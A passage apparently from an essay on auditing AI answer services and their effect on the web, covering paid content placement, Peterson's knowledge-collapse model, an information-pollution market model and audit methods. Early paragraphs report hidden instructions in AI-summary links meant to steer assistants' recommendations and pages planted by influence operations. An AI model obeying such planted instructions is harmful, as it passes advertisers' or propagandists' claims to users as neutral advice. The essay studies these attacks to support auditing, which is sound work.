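Some companies now publish web content mainly so that AI services will find and repeat it. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe an industry that places articles and reviews on clients' sites and outside platforms, then tracks how often AI answers mention the client. This can be harmless, as when a manufacturer makes accurate specifications easier to find, but it does harm when the content includes invented statistics or fake endorsements.

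Wen and colleagues cite a Microsoft report that links offering an AI summary contained hidden instructions meant to make assistants recommend particular companies. They also cite a 2026 incident in China in which chatbots allegedly recommended fictitious or poor products. Political groups also try to manipulate chatbots. NewsGuard found that Russian influence operations had planted pages for this purpose.

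Readers can recognise a labelled advertisement, but they can't tell when a chatbot is repeating an advertiser's claim as neutral advice. Checking whether the cited sources support the chatbot's answer would not reveal that the claim came from an advertiser.

### Knowledge collapse

Peterson defines "knowledge collapse" as a progressive narrowing of the information available to people, and of what they think is available and useful. In his model, 25 people repeatedly choose between doing their own research, using a cheaper AI source, and doing nothing. A bell-shaped curve represents the truth, with common knowledge in the middle and rare or specialised knowledge at the edges.

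A person's own research can find anything on the curve. The AI source covers only the part within 0.75 standard deviations of the middle, which leaves out over two-fifths of it. The latest 100 findings make up the public's picture of the truth. Peterson measures how far that picture, *p*, is from the true curve, *q*, with the Hellinger distance:

*H = √(½ ∫(√p(x) − √q(x))² dx)*

The distance is 0 if the curves are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. With no discount on AI, it was 0.09 at the end of the simulation. It was 0.22 when AI was 20% cheaper, which Peterson describes as 2.3 times further from the truth, and 0.40 when AI was half price.

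Collapse is not inevitable in the model. People earn more when a finding moves public knowledge closer to the truth, so rare knowledge becomes more valuable as others neglect it. If they notice this quickly, they go back to doing their own research. The damage is also small if the AI source covers almost the whole curve. Public knowledge keeps narrowing only if each new generation assumes that what the last one knew was complete.

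In this model, the AI source supplies no false information, so an auditor who checked only accuracy would pass every answer while public knowledge narrowed. The auditor would also have to measure variety. Peterson tried this by asking several language models what philosophers say human well-being depends on. Aristotle accounted for as much as a fifth of the names and schools in the answers to the simplest questions. Asking for thinkers from a specific part of the world produced a much more varied list.

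The model contains no auditor, but Peterson recommends monitoring the variety of AI output, separating human-written text from AI text, and protecting specialised knowledge.

### A model of information pollution

Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI*, model a market where producers make high- or low-quality content, a platform decides what to promote, and consumers decide whether to check it. They assume that AI can replace workers in low-quality production but only assist them in high-quality production. Cheaper AI therefore cuts the cost of low-quality content more than that of high-quality content. They identify three market failures, each with its own remedy.

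| Market failure | What goes wrong | Recommended policy |
|---|---|---|
| **Production** | Producers of bad content don't pay for the harm it does | A tax equal to that harm |
| **Platform governance** | The platform profits from promoting content that harms users | A legal duty to consider users' interests as well as profit |
| **Information commons** | Checking content helps everyone, but the person who checks bears the cost | Compulsory standards for showing where content came from |

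In a simulation with 100 producers and 300 consumers, a combination of policies raised welfare by 2.3%, more than any other option. But low-quality content's share of attention barely fell, from 0.774 to 0.753, and trust declined. The simulation also represented a tax on low-quality content by giving the platform a larger cut of producers' revenue, which isn't the same thing. These results are a weak guide to what the policies would do in practice.

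This model has no auditor either, although Zhang and Zhang propose an index of information pollution that a regulator could use to adjust the tax. An independent auditor could measure the index, but the model doesn't include the cost of that work or the auditor's incentives. Zhang and Zhang also assume that people can agree on which content is bad, and they acknowledge that policies of this kind can lead to censorship.

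### What an audit could check

An auditor could take a random sample of the pages a service cites and trace each important claim back to its origin. This would reveal when five cited pages all copied the same press release. Wen and colleagues suggest detecting attempts to influence answers by asking a service the same questions every day for two weeks and then weekly, and recording which sources it cites. They estimate that this would cost $50 to $300 if the auditor uses APIs. However, Encarnación and colleagues found that ChatGPT's API and chat window cited almost entirely different pages, so the auditor should test the chat window too.

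The auditor can't rely on publishers to disclose their use of AI. Allaham and Diakopoulos looked at 200 pages that Pangram had flagged and found no disclosures. Compulsory labels might not help much. In the model in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026), they benefit a platform only when AI content is moderately good and moderately cheap to make. When AI content is very good, labels discourage people from producing it, because audiences value labelled content less. Checking whether a cited page is right would often be more useful to an auditor than checking whether AI wrote it.

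An audit could also measure how quickly corrections take effect. The auditor would choose facts that an official source had recently corrected, ask the service about them every day, and record how long it kept giving the old version. A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that in each round of copying, a share *a* of correct pages becomes wrong and a share *c* of wrong pages gets corrected. In the long run:

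*share of pages that are wrong = a / (a + c)*

If *a* is 3% and *c* is 10%, about 23% of pages end up wrong. Either halving *a* or doubling *c* reduces this to about 13%. The figures are invented, but they show that faster correction can help as much as preventing new errors.

To measure the visits a service sends to publishers, the provider could hide AI answers from a random 1% of searches and compare how often people click with and without them. The auditor would check the method and publish the results separately for different types of publisher, since an average could hide heavy losses among local newspapers. Xu and colleagues want Google to share data with independent researchers so that such measurements become routine. In the EU, auditors have some basis for asking about traffic because the DSA refers to media pluralism. But visits don't measure accuracy, because sensational sites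 attract readers too.

### Why auditing one provider may not be enough

The web is a shared resource, so one provider's improvement can have little effect on it. Suppose an audited service produces 20% of the copies in the example above and halves the rate at which it introduces errors. The average value of *a* falls only from 3% to 2.7%, and the share of wrong pages falls from 23% to 21%. The audited service would also keep reading pages that contain other services' mistakes.

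An audit of a chatbot may not cover most of the AI text that people publish. A content farm can bypass the audited chatbot by using an API or running a freely available model on its own computers. If an audit made one service better at rejecting planted pages, the people who plant them could target its rivals instead.

Providers also have a weak incentive to send readers to newspapers, because a provider that does so keeps fewer people on its own page, while every AI service benefits from the reporting those newspapers produce. Common rules for all large providers would reduce this disadvantage. Google is a partial exception because it handles about 90% of web searches, so an audit that changed how its overviews treat publishers could have a noticeable effect by itself.

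### Could AI make the web better?

The loop can also spread accurate information. If the chatbot had told the parenting blogger about Scotland's own payment, the blog would have become a useful source for other parents and for later chatbots. AI text improves the web when it is more accurate than what people would otherwise have published, and an audit that reduces a chatbot's errors makes this more likely.

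Some evidence supports this more hopeful view. In NPR's test, chatbots were less likely than search engines to fail completely at correcting false stories. Xu and colleagues found that 14.2% of the links in AI Overviews went to social media and similar sites, compared with 49.9% of the ordinary results.

AI search doesn't necessarily narrow what people read, either. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyses a late-2024 experiment in which 37,561 readers used The Washington Post's own search tool. Some saw an AI answer, citing up to five articles, above the usual results. The paper reports that AI search spread readers' collective attention more widely and increased the information they had in common. This is evidence against the narrowing that Peterson fears, at least on one site. It is less reassuring about publishers' income, because the tool drew only on the Post's own articles,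 and readers satisfied with the AI answer were still on the Post's website.
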